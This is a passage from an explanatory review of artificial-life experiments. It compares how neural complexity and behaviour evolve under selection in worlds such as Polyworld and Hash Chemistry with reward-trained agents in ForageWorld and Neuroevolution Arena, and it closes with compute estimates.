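The measure is high when neurons do different things but still depend on one another. Random noise scores zero, and so would a network that never fires. Adding a third neuron that copies two identical ones leaves the score unchanged, but adding one that combines two independent neurons raises it from 0 to 2 bits.

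The complexity formula does not measure intelligence. It has no terms for food, danger or children, so a network can score well while its agent starves. Complexity could at most be a sign of intelligence, and researchers have to check whether it is.

### A rise that stopped at "good enough"

Yaeger and colleagues ran ten pairs of simulations for 30,000 steps each, or about 400 generations. For roughly the first 4,000 steps, complexity rose faster with selection than without it. This is good evidence that selection was driving complexity up, since the paired runs differed in little else. Complexity then levelled off in the runs with selection, while drift continued in the others. By about step 7,000 the runs without selection had caught up, and from about step 8,000 to the end their agents were significantly more complex.

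The researchers attribute the plateau to the spread of a "good enough" way of living through the population. Most further changes to the network would have made it worse, so selection removed them. Complexity rose again in three of the ten populations after step 20,000, apparently because a better strategy appeared and spread. A plateau therefore need not be permanent, but these late rises only brought the populations to about the level that drift had already reached.

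The random runs levelled off for a different reason. A Polyworld genome has a fixed number of bits, and once random mutation has left about half of them on, more mutation only changes which ones are on. With an unlimited genome, drift might have kept adding complexity.

The researchers reported differences in both directions, but their threshold for significance, a t-value of 1.833, suits a test for a difference in only one. Williams (2019), in *Neural Correlates of Adaptive Behavior*, largely resolves this problem for the early rise, having run ten new pairs in the same kind of world and found the early advantage again with a two-sided test. Williams also calculated complexity by feeding random noise into each agent's network, so the result doesn't depend on what the agents saw during their lives.

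Gene diversity followed a similar pattern. Williams compared the diversity of each gene under selection with its diversity in the paired random run. For the first few thousand steps, diversity was higher under selection, as expected if populations were moving away from their poorly adapted founders. Later it was lower, because selection was removing departures from a strategy that worked.

### When complexity goes with useful behaviour

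If the early rise in complexity reflects better behaviour, the agents should have become better at living in their world at about the same time. Yaeger (2009) looked at where they gathered in *How evolution guides complexity*. The world had a patch of food at each end, one with 80% of the food and the other with 20%. Under selection, most agents had moved into the patches by about step 4,000, split between them in roughly those proportions. Their distribution changed little after step 7,000. Complexity stopped rising at about the time the agents had adapted to this world.

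Agents in the random runs never distributed themselves in this way, although their networks ended up more complex. Yaeger also tried selecting for complexity directly. The program kept a list of the most complex agents that had ever lived, and bred new agents only from that list.

| How agents became parents | Average complexity reached | Did agents gather at the food? |
|---|---|---|
| By surviving and mating | 0.275 | Yes |
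| At random | 0.33 | No |
| By having complex networks | About 0.9 | No |

Selecting for complexity roughly tripled it, but by around step 6,000 most of these agents were spinning in small circles and ignoring food and one another. Yaeger suggests that spinning produces images that change constantly but resemble the ones just before, a mixture of variety and order that scores highly on the complexity measure. Later their behaviour became more varied, but they still did not look for food.

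Complexity therefore went with useful behaviour only when natural selection had produced the complexity, so a measurement of complexity alone cannot show that agents behave usefully. If the networks in a simulated world become three times as complex, the agents may be foraging better or just spinning.

### Do harder worlds produce more complex agents?

If complexity stops rising once agents have mastered their world, it should rise further in a harder one. Williams tested this with three versions of Polyworld that supplied energy at the same average rate. In the simplest, small pieces of food grew everywhere, and agents did well enough by circling and eating whatever appeared. In the next, the pieces gradually became ten times as large but appeared a tenth as often, so agents had to spot food and travel to it. The hardest version added red poison, which could kill a healthy agent in one meal.

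After 20,000 steps, complexity was higher in the foraging world than in the simple one, and higher still with poison. The differences were highly significant, but the tests seem to treat every agent as a separate observation. Agents in one run are related, so the ten runs of each world provide less independent evidence than thousands of unrelated agents would. Williams divided C by the number of neurons, so networks could not score higher just by containing more copies of the same circuit.

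This supports the more modest of the two hopes for "increasingly intelligent" agents, that each richer world produces more complex agents, up to its own limit. It doesn't show that complexity keeps rising indefinitely in one world. Williams also found that the networks in all three worlds stored very little information from one moment to the next. Even when there was poison, agents could survive mostly by reacting to what was in front of them, much as the Harvard agents have to.

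A world can also become harder by changing. Some biologists think large brains evolved because they help animals cope with changing conditions (the cognitive buffer hypothesis). Others stress that brains use a lot of energy, which animals may struggle to find in a seasonal climate (the expensive brain hypothesis).

Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025), in *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, evolved agents in a 20 × 20 grid world with ten edible items of one colour and ten poisonous items of another. An agent lived through one, two, three or four seasons, and the colours of both kinds of item changed with each season. Mutations could add neurons and connections to an agent's network. They ran each condition 20 times, for 400 generations per run.

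When network size didn't affect energy use, networks grew to similar sizes regardless of the number of seasons. In other runs, the energy an agent used per step rose in proportion to its network's size. An agent with a network twice the starting size needed one extra meal every 100 steps to replace the extra energy it used. In these runs, more seasons produced smaller networks. Networks that evolved with four seasons were significantly smaller than those that evolved with one or two.

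Heesom-Green and colleagues explain this by saying that agents with four seasons ate less, so they had less energy for a network. These agents ate about 3.6 fewer items per life than agents with one season, after subtracting poisonous items. The larger networks that evolved when networks used no energy had no clear benefit either, since agents with them did not eat significantly more than agents in the same conditions whose smaller networks did use energy.

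Mutation, rather than selection, also seems to explain part of the growth of the cost-free networks. Mutation could add a neuron with a probability of 0.5 but never delete one directly, although a neuron could disappear after losing its connections. When the researchers assigned fitness at random, networks had about the same structure as networks of the same size that had evolved to find food. The balance they measured between specialised groups of neurons and connections across the whole network therefore seems to have come mainly from size and mutation.

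The experiment is a weaker test of the cognitive buffer hypothesis than it appears. A colour that was edible in one season was never poisonous in another, so an agent only had to recognise up to eight colours instead of two and did not have to notice when the season changed. The sequence of seasons was also the same in every life, and the networks had no memory. Agents would need more flexibility if a colour that was edible in one season became poisonous in another.

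These agents also had a set task. Each learned by reinforcement, with a reward for food and a penalty for poison, and the program bred the next generation from the top-scoring tenth. Running low on energy lowered an agent's score but did not kill it. The results therefore show how a scoring penalty can limit network size, but not what survival alone would produce.

### Is there a drive towards complexity in nature?

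Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, accepts that the most complex organisms have become more complex over time but argues that the overall trend is passive. If so, the evolution of people from bacteria doesn't refute the idea that selection stops at "good enough".

Bacteria and similar simple cells still outnumber all other organisms and live in more places, which is part of the evidence that selection doesn't generally favour complexity. If it did, most lineages should have become more complex, but only a minority have. Many have become simpler. Dust mites have lost their stomachs, and some cavefish have lost their eyes. In dogs and Tasmanian devils, tumour cells have evolved into parasites that spread from one animal to another, so some single-celled organisms are descended from mammals.

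A passive trend can still involve a lot of selection. Selection favoured larger brains in our ancestors and smaller eyes in cavefish, and if such local trends point in different directions, there is no overall bias. The Polyworld results fit this account. Yaeger and colleagues found strong selection throughout their runs, first for greater complexity and then for stability, and they accept that the trend over the whole history of life may be passive.

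Miconi also questions whether competition must make opponents more complex. A simple opponent may exploit a weak point in a complicated one, as parasites often do. Competition can still raise complexity, as it did in Avida, where parasites drove their hosts to evolve harder functions.

According to Miconi, evolution will keep raising the maximum complexity only under three conditions:

1. Useful designs of any complexity must be possible.
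2. The search must not impose an upper limit on complexity.
3. More of the possible next steps must lead to successful designs that are at least as complex as the present maximum than to designs that would make their own parents unsuccessful.

The last condition is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose the most complex agents in a population could produce 20 new kinds of successful offspring. If 15 are at least as complex as their parents and 5 are simple parasites that would wipe the parents out, complexity will tend to grow. If the numbers are reversed, evolution is likely to destroy complex designs before more complex ones can evolve from them. Random search would not have this problem, but it would take impossibly long to find complex designs that work.

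This explains how evolution can both create complexity and prevent it, but it is less useful for prediction, because nobody can list the possible offspring of a network with thousands of weights and work out which would succeed. Miconi observes that artificial systems seem strongly biased against continued growth in complexity, whereas nature seems to have no bias either way, so even removing the bias from a simulated world would be an achievement.

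### Counting new things that last

Complexity is only one sign of open-ended evolution, which also requires new kinds of things to keep appearing. Random mutation produces new genes forever, so in the 1990s Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed activity statistics to count only those that last.

Each gene, or another component the researcher chooses, gets a counter that goes up each step it is present. The researcher also needs a run without selection to see how high the counters go by chance. If no gene in that run lasts longer than 500 steps, a gene that lasts 2,000 steps in the real run has probably been useful. Evolution counts as unbounded if useful components keep arriving and the total activity keeps growing.

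Bedau and colleagues found increasing activity of this kind in biological evolution. According to Yaeger, no artificial system had shown it until Alastair Channon's work on Geb in 2001. Geb is a world in which neural networks control simulated animals that compete without a set task, and Channon claimed that its evolution counted as unbounded under these statistics. This is stronger evidence than a researcher's impression that new behaviour keeps appearing. But a gene can last a long time without producing anything complex, and a succession of simple parasites could also keep activity growing.

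The MODES toolbox, which Emily Dolson and colleagues published in 2019, measures change, novelty, complexity and ecological diversity separately, after filtering out lineages that soon disappear.

Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024), in *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*, used a complexity measure much like the one in MODES. Their organisms are groups of cells on a 120 × 120 grid, and each cell runs a small evolving program. The researchers disabled instructions one at a time and made the altered program compete with the original. An instruction counted towards complexity if disabling it made the program do worse, which ties complexity to usefulness more closely than Polyworld's measure does.

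The study followed one population, chosen from 40 for its unusual shapes, through about 20,000 cell generations. Ten distinct body forms appeared. The number of instructions that mattered jumped from 25 to 43 when one of these forms arose and peaked at 48 before the run was half over. It later levelled off and fell, although the programs kept growing, from about 800 instructions to 1,500. In one late form, fewer than 10 instructions mattered, down from more than 30, yet an example of it consistently beat the preceding population.

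Part of the decline may come from the test, because longer programs ran more slowly, so later competitions covered fewer generations and could miss small effects. Even so, the simplified winner is clear evidence that a population can produce something new and better adapted while losing complexity. Moreno and colleagues conclude that novelty, adaptation and complexity are only loosely connected.

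### Growth without a ceiling

Complexity may stall because these worlds leave too little room for it. Hash Chemistry is a family of models designed to remove that limit. In the grid version, each occupied cell has one of 1,000 types, and occupied cells that touch form a structure. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns any input into an effectively arbitrary number, gives each structure a score. The program picks two occupied cells at random, compares the structures they belong to and copies the one with the higher score over the other, with some mutations and cell deaths.

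The number of possible structures grows quickly with size. A single cell can be any of 1,000 types, but there are about 500,000 possible unordered pairs and about 167 million possible sets of three. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best single cell will score about 0.999 and the best pair about 0.999998. However good the present structures are, some slightly larger structure is almost certainly better.

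*Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) reports that this was enough for unbounded growth in a version without a grid, where structures are just collections of types. But those populations had little diversity, and the structures only competed over scores.

How large structures grew depended on the size of the grid. In grids up to about 300 cells wide, structures stayed at two or three cells on average, though new patterns kept appearing through all 20,000 steps. In grids 320 to 400 cells wide, a single structure grew out of control in at least half of the runs and eventually filled about 65% of the space.

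The program picks cells rather than structures, so a structure that covers more cells enters more contests and gets more chances to copy itself. Better designs contributed little to this growth, and the average score tended to fall as structures grew. On small grids, the edges cut off growing structures before they could take over. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite edges so that nothing was cut off, runaway growth occurred in 29 of 30 runs, even on the smaller grids.

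They describe size as only a simple stand-in for complexity, because a designer who removes the limit on growth can get a giant structure that wins by taking up space. Comparisons between worlds of different sizes can also mislead, since a bigger world may favour traits unrelated to ability. In JaxLife, too, adding agents changed what happened but did not make it steadily more complex.

### What the Harvard runs suggest

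The Harvard team tracked populations, actions and resources, none of which measures complexity, so its runs give only indirect evidence about whether complexity keeps rising. Most of that evidence points to a plateau. The miners' population on the 256 × 256 beach stayed largely stable to the end of the run, and populations in the ocean settled within about 500,000 steps.

The runs were long enough for further change to occur. Agents with vision in the 512 × 512 ocean had an average lifespan of at most about 90 steps, so two million steps cover more than 20,000 lifetimes, compared with about 400 generations in the Polyworld experiments.

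Evolution may continue after a population stabilizes. The world has room for only so many agents, so they could become better at competing without becoming more numerous. But a stable population suggests that its members were no longer becoming much more efficient with energy. Some populations faced new problems later, such as the second wall of biomass on one island, but clearing it only required a skill the agents already had.

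The fixed size of the networks limits their complexity in principle and breaks Miconi's first condition, but it probably isn't what stopped these agents. A standard network has 22,465 16-bit weights, so it could hold up to about 360,000 bits of information, far more than a few rules for mining require. The lack of memory is a more immediate limit, and the beach may also offer little reward for cleverer behavior once agents can mine.

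If the networks could grow, drift alone might enlarge them, so a researcher would need a null model before treating growth as progress. This model could be simpler than Polyworld's. A program could replay the births and deaths from a finished run on a separate set of networks that control nothing, copying and mutating a random network at each birth and deleting a random one at each death. The researcher could then feed the same sensor readings to both sets and see which properties selection had changed and whether they were still changing late in the run.

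The researcher could test whether agents were still improving by saving some from step 500,000 and others from step two million, then releasing equal numbers of both on a fresh copy of their beach. Moreno and colleagues ran similar contests between successive stages of their population. The later stage clearly won 57 of 100 tests and clearly lost 20, so later agents are not always better. If the later Harvard agents won on their own beach but did no better than the earlier ones on unfamiliar maps, they would have adapted further to that beach without becoming more intelligent in the broader sense.

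## How does evolution under survival compare with training by reward?

Reinforcement learning could in principle teach a Harvard network to mine, since the DIRT simulator works with both evolution and reinforcement learning, but Bejjani and colleagues did not try this. We therefore have to compare the methods by looking at how each one improves a network, at agents that other researchers trained by reward in similar worlds, and at one experiment that combined evolution and learning in a single ecology.

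### Why a reward teaches faster

After a batch of experience, a learning algorithm calculates whether a small increase in each weight would have made the rewarded actions more likely. It then changes all the weights at once, each in the direction that helps. Mutation also changes all the weights at once, but in random directions.

A typical mutation of a Harvard network moves its weights a total distance of about 4.5, but the movement along any one useful direction has a standard deviation of only 0.03. Suppose performance rises by G for every unit that the weights move in the best direction. A child's performance then typically differs from its parent's by about 0.03G. The best of 1,000 children is on average 3.2 standard deviations better than the parent, a gain of about 0.1G. A learning step of size 4.5 in exactly the best direction would gain 4.5G, or 45 times as much.

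Real learning algorithms do less well than in this example, because they estimate the best direction from limited experience and can trust the estimate only over short steps. Selection also does less well, because it doesn't reliably pick the best of 1,000 children; for example, some with excellent weights are born where there is no food.

The disadvantage grows with the size of the network. In a network with d weights, the whole mutation is √d times as large as its useful part. That is about 150 times for a Harvard network and about 2,500 times for one with 6.5 million weights.

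Selection also makes little use of each agent's experience. Suppose an agent finds 20 meals, has one child and then walks too far inland and dies. With a reward for food and a penalty for death, a learning algorithm could make the actions that led to each meal more likely and the ones that led inland less likely. Under selection, only the one child counts. In many learning systems, all the agents also share a network, so one agent's mistake can change how the others behave.

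Evolution can still compete on some tasks. *Neuroevolution Arena* (Ge and Cheng, 2026) cites work from 2017 in which evolution strategies matched reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks. An evolution strategy tries many slightly altered copies of a network and uses their scores to decide how to change the original. This requires a score, which a survival-only world doesn't provide.

### What selection offers in return

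With selection, nobody has to decide which behaviour earns points, but the designer still has to decide what kills an agent, and that choice can have much the same effect. In one of two survival worlds that Schmidgall and Hays made from the video game Boxing, an organism died when its opponent took the lead. Early organisms won quickly, but winning at 100 points ended the game and their lives, so more cautious fighters replaced them, dodging punches and scoring only when they had to.

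The other world had the same game and differed only in its rule for dying, which made a single punch fatal. The organisms there evolved to stand in a corner and jab constantly, while the programmed opponent kept walking into the punches and backing away.

Selection can also improve traits that a learning algorithm can't easily adjust. To change a weight, the algorithm has to calculate how that weight affects the agent's actions. Selection doesn't require this calculation, so it can act on any inherited trait, including body size and the number of eyes.

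A third advantage is variety. Each Harvard agent has its own network, so different strategies can coexist, as the travellers and patient foragers did in the world of Hamon and colleagues. An algorithm that trains one shared network has to fit every strategy into that network. But variety doesn't always last on its own. Ge and Cheng added a rule to their evolving world that could trigger extra mutations whenever one group of similar networks made up more than half of the population.

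### Neural MMO and hide-and-seek

Neural MMO, a 2019 project by Joseph Suarez and colleagues, used reward to train agents only to survive in a large multiplayer game world. Bejjani and colleagues point out that its experiments had at most 128 agents at a time and that no agent inherited anything from a parent. Wang and colleagues list its successor, Neural MMO 2, as having deaths but no births. Survival is the learning algorithm's goal in these worlds, but living longer doesn't give an agent more descendants.

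In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, Bowen Baker and colleagues trained small teams of agents in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned reward for staying out of sight, and seekers for finding them. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away. The reward rule stayed the same throughout, and each team's new problems came from the other team's strategies.

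This weakens one argument for survival-only worlds, since agents trained by reward can also set one another new problems.

Later work modeled animal feeding more closely. A forager in a patch of food has to decide when to leave. Under the marginal value theorem from ecology, the best time to leave, in simple conditions, is when the forager's rate of intake in the patch would fall below its average rate over the whole habitat, including travel time.

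Suppose each patch gives 12, 9, 6 and then 3 units in successive steps, and the next patch is three steps away. A forager that leaves after three mouthfuls gets 27 units in six steps, or 4.5 per step, so it shouldn't stay for a fourth mouthful of only 3 units. If the next patch is nine steps away, leaving then gives only 2.25 per step, so the forager should stay for the fourth.

*Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022) reports that reward-trained agents learned to make this trade-off in a three-dimensional world. Their behaviour was close to optimal when the researchers accounted for later rewards counting for less in training.

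### What agents learned in ForageWorld

The Harvard agents have no memory, so their evolution can't show whether a foraging world would lead agents to remember and plan. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studied this with reward-trained agents in a world called ForageWorld. An agent lives alone among predators in a 96 × 96 grid and sees the 9 × 11 cells around it. It has to sleep, drink from lakes and eat cows, which become scarce where it hunts them. Each life is on a new map.

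The reward at each step depends on four levels, which are health, food, drink and energy:

R = 0.1 × (1 + s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄),

where each s is 1 if that level is above 5, −1 if it is below 5 and 0 if it is exactly 5. An agent with all four above 5 earns 0.5 per step. The paper states that the reward is positive only when all four are above the threshold, but its formula still gives 0.3 when one is below. Either way, the reward says nothing about exploring, remembering or avoiding predators. This is the kind of case that Silver and colleagues had in mind in *Reward is enough*, where a simple goal in a complicated world requires many abilities.

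The network has about 6.5 million weights and a memory of 512 numbers that it updates at every step, and it was trained for three billion steps. For a long time the agents used a "fishing" strategy, staying near their starting point and waiting. After about 20,000 network updates, or roughly 1.3 billion steps, they fairly suddenly began to travel further and balance food against water. So training by reward can also get stuck on a mediocre strategy for a long time.

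Simmons-Edler and colleagues then froze the weights and watched the agents on maps they had never seen. The agents first explored in widening loops, much as ants and bees do, and later returned to food patches by direct routes. When choosing between known patches, they favoured those they had visited recently and those where they had seen more cows and met fewer predators.

The best evidence that this behaviour uses memory is that agents with a memoryless network performed much worse, often got trapped in small loops and died sooner.

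The evidence for planning comes from decoding, a method neuroscientists use to find out what brain activity represents. The researchers recorded the agent's 512 memory values at each step and fitted a simple formula to estimate its past and future positions from them. They fitted the formula on the first three-quarters of each life and tested it on the last quarter. It did better than a baseline guess for positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past and future.

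That doesn't establish that the agents plan. An agent that usually follows the same route is predictable even if it never compares routes. The signal also depended on training the network on a second task, predicting the agent's position relative to where it started. Without that task, decoding accuracy fell to chance and agents performed worse in large arenas. Their paths still looked much the same, so the return trips may not need the decoded signal. A stronger test of planning would be to block a familiar route and see whether the agent immediately takes a good detour.

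Evidence also suggests that explicit prediction improves some foraging decisions. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) compared standard learners with agents that also learned a model to predict what would happen next. The agents with this model behaved more like many animals in how they left food patches. The paper concludes that anticipation, and not the pursuit of reward alone, makes these decisions efficient.

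ForageWorld shows that pressure to stay alive can lead to memory-guided behaviour when the network has a memory and is trained by reward. The Harvard experiments lacked both, so we can't attribute the difference in behaviour to reward alone.

### Evolution and learning in the same arena

Neuroevolution Arena is the closest thing to a direct comparison. Ge and Cheng filled a 100 × 100 grid with cells that gather energy, breed and fight, each with its own network. They divided the network into a perception layer, which processes what the cell senses, and three decision layers, which choose its action. They then compared three ways of changing the weights:

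- **Evolution alone:** all layers change through mutation and the mixing of parents' weights.
- **Evolution with learning:** the perception layer evolves, and the decision layers learn from reward during life.
- **Learning in all layers:** no layer mutates, and children inherit an average of their parents' weights, apart from an output layer that starts at random.

Cells still had to survive and breed in all three versions, so none of them tests learning without selection. Ge and Cheng ran each version with a small network of 12,480 weights and a wide one of 41,344. They ran each of the six combinations three times, for 50,000 generations per run.

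With the small network, evolution alone reached an average training score of about 150,000, compared with 335,000 for evolution with learning and 299,000 for learning in all layers. But the learning cells were rewarded for successful births, so they were trained on part of what the score measures, which is a cell's age plus ten points for each birth and a little for energy. The learning cells also lived more than twice as long as the cells that only evolved, but the cells that only evolved formed the largest population, about 6,000 compared with 5,000.

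Ge and Cheng used frozen evaluation to compare networks in direct competition. They saved the weights of one top-performing cell from each run and switched off learning and mutation. They released 600 copies of each of two networks on the same grid for 5,000 steps. Cells still bred and died, but every child was an exact copy of its parent. The winner was the network with the larger population over the whole match. Freezing the networks ensures that a win reflects what they had already acquired, but it also removes any advantage from learning during the match.

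Each combination faced each of the other five three times, once for each run. Each pairing took place in three settings, two that allowed cooperation and one that allowed attacks, and the average across the three settings decided the result. The table shows how many of its 15 pairings each combination won.

| Network | Evolution alone | Evolution with learning | Learning in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
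| Small | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Wide | 2 | 5 | 9 |

The small network that only evolved won most often, despite its low training score. With the wide network, the order reversed. This fits the earlier argument that selection works less well as the number of weights grows, while learning can use a larger network. But three runs are too few to establish that.

Two equally good opponents will split three pairings 2–1 three times out of four, and one of them will win 3–0 the rest of the time. If all six combinations were equally good, we would therefore expect about 11 of the 15 match-ups to be split, and 11 were. One opponent would have to win six pairings out of six for the probability of a sweep by chance to fall below 5%. The wide evolved network's poor record is more striking, since it lost three of its five match-ups 3–0. But the same three saved networks played all 15 of its pairings, so one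 or two unlucky runs could explain much of it.

Ge and Cheng's 198 matches and survival tests don't solve this problem because, as they state, repeating a match with the same saved network doesn't show what another training run would have produced. They also ran nine contests with all six combinations at once, and five of the six won at least one. In a test of recovery after 97% of the cells had died, no population regrew to the required 5,000, so the test couldn't distinguish between them.

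The program also had faults. In training, a parent looking for a mate could select the cell reserved for its child, which was empty but still held old data. The experiment is most useful as a warning that a high training score may not predict success in an ecology.

### Letting the reward evolve

Researchers can also combine the two methods by letting a population change its own rewards. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) did this with simulated creatures called Ents, which eat plants, mate and learn throughout their lives. Bailey notes that a reward only for surviving offspring would come too rarely to teach Ents the many steps needed to produce them. More frequent rewards for eating or collecting things work better, until the world changes and one of these rewards starts to encourage harmful behavior.

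An Ent's reward is a weighted sum of what happens to it. At the start, an offspring was worth 1 point, a unit of food 0.3, a collected coin 0.3 and an early death −1. Coins were useless to an Ent and took time to collect. Bailey then increased the supply from 10 coins every ten seconds to more than 100, so that Ents that kept collecting them would neglect food and mating.

Each Ent inherits these values from its mother, along with an expectation of how much reward of each kind it should have collected by a given age. Offspring value coins slightly more if their mother collected more reward from coins than expected, and slightly less if she collected less. This rule alone doesn't favour sensible values, but selection does, because Ents that chase coins have fewer offspring to pass their values on to.

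| What could change | Survived a faster rise in coins | Survived a slower rise in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour, through learning | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and rewards | 10 of 12 | 8 of 10 |
| Behaviour, rewards and genes | 0 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

Learning with fixed rewards kept populations alive about 50% longer, but the Ents kept learning to collect coins. When rewards could change, the reward for a coin fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 in the populations that survived. This is strong evidence that a population can abandon a harmful goal without a designer changing it.

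It may have worked because selection only had to tune six reward values, while learning, which is better suited to large networks, adjusted the weights. All the Ents also shared one network, so each could benefit from what the others learned.

Bailey chose the first rewards by trial and error, so the Ents modified a working set of goals rather than inventing one. When coins became a strong poison, all 12 populations died out. Letting genes for traits such as body size and lifespan evolve also made survival less likely when coins increased quickly. Adding more kinds of adaptation may not help if they interfere with one another.

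### How much computation have these worlds had?

The Harvard runs are large for artificial life but tiny beside other uses of computing. In the largest ocean, about 63,000 agents with vision each used a network of about 22,500 weights at every step. A simple network performs about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition, as Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, explains. Over two million steps, that comes to

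2,000,000 × 63,000 × 22,500 × 2 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁵ operations.

The actual runs stopped at 1.7 million steps, which lowers the estimate to about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations. Neither estimate includes the operations needed to simulate the landscape and the agents' bodies or to create new networks. At full capacity, the processor performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which gives an upper limit of about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations over 14 hours.

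By the same count, the ForageWorld network performed about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations in training just to choose its actions. That is about seven times the Harvard figure, although the Harvard agents took about 40 times as many actions. Training by reward therefore used more computation here, despite using less experience. The tasks and networks differ too much for this comparison to measure either method's efficiency.

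| | What the figure includes | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Harvard ocean, full length | The agents' networks | 6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Grok 4 | The training of one AI model | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Natural evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

The figure for Grok 4, a 2025 model, is an estimate by Epoch AI, which in July 2026 listed the model's training run as the largest known. By that estimate, training Grok 4 took about 80 billion times as many operations as the Harvard networks used, or ten million times as many as the processor could have performed at full capacity during the Harvard run. Epoch AI also estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, so a 2026 model on that trend would use about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations.

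Cotra estimates the computation in evolution by multiplying about 10²⁵ operations per second, for all the animal brains alive at one time, by about 10¹⁶ seconds, or some 300 million years. Both numbers are rounded to the nearest power of ten, and the first depends on how many computer operations it takes to match a working neuron. Anyone using the result as a forecast must also assume that our methods would search about as efficiently as natural selection. Cotra gave this approach a weight of 10% in the final forecast.

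Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, doubts the estimate because repeating evolution would also require simulating the animals' environment, which could take much more computation. The true amount could also be much lower, since most of the brains counted belonged to animals that were not our ancestors, and a designer could leave out much of what evolution did.

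### What the success of trained AI shows

The strongest AI systems of 2026 came from training on human data and reward, not from survival in a simulated world. In 2020, Cotra outlined the basic method of training a network to predict a huge amount of human text, then improving it through reinforcement learning with rewards based on people's ratings. The success of these systems is good evidence that training is the better choice for anyone who wants a capable system soon.

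The comparison is weaker evidence about what evolution could do, because nobody has given a survival-only world resources comparable to those used in training by reward. More computation might not help much if the agents still had no memory and their world required only mining.

The success of these systems also doesn't show how much is due to reward and how much to human data. A language model learns from text by people who already had language, mathematics and science, so it doesn't have to discover them. The human intelligence that produced that text is a product of natural selection. The Harvard agents start with random weights and have no one to learn from. ForageWorld's agents are a closer match to the Harvard agents because they also started without human examples. After three billion steps, they were good at finding cows and avoiding predators.
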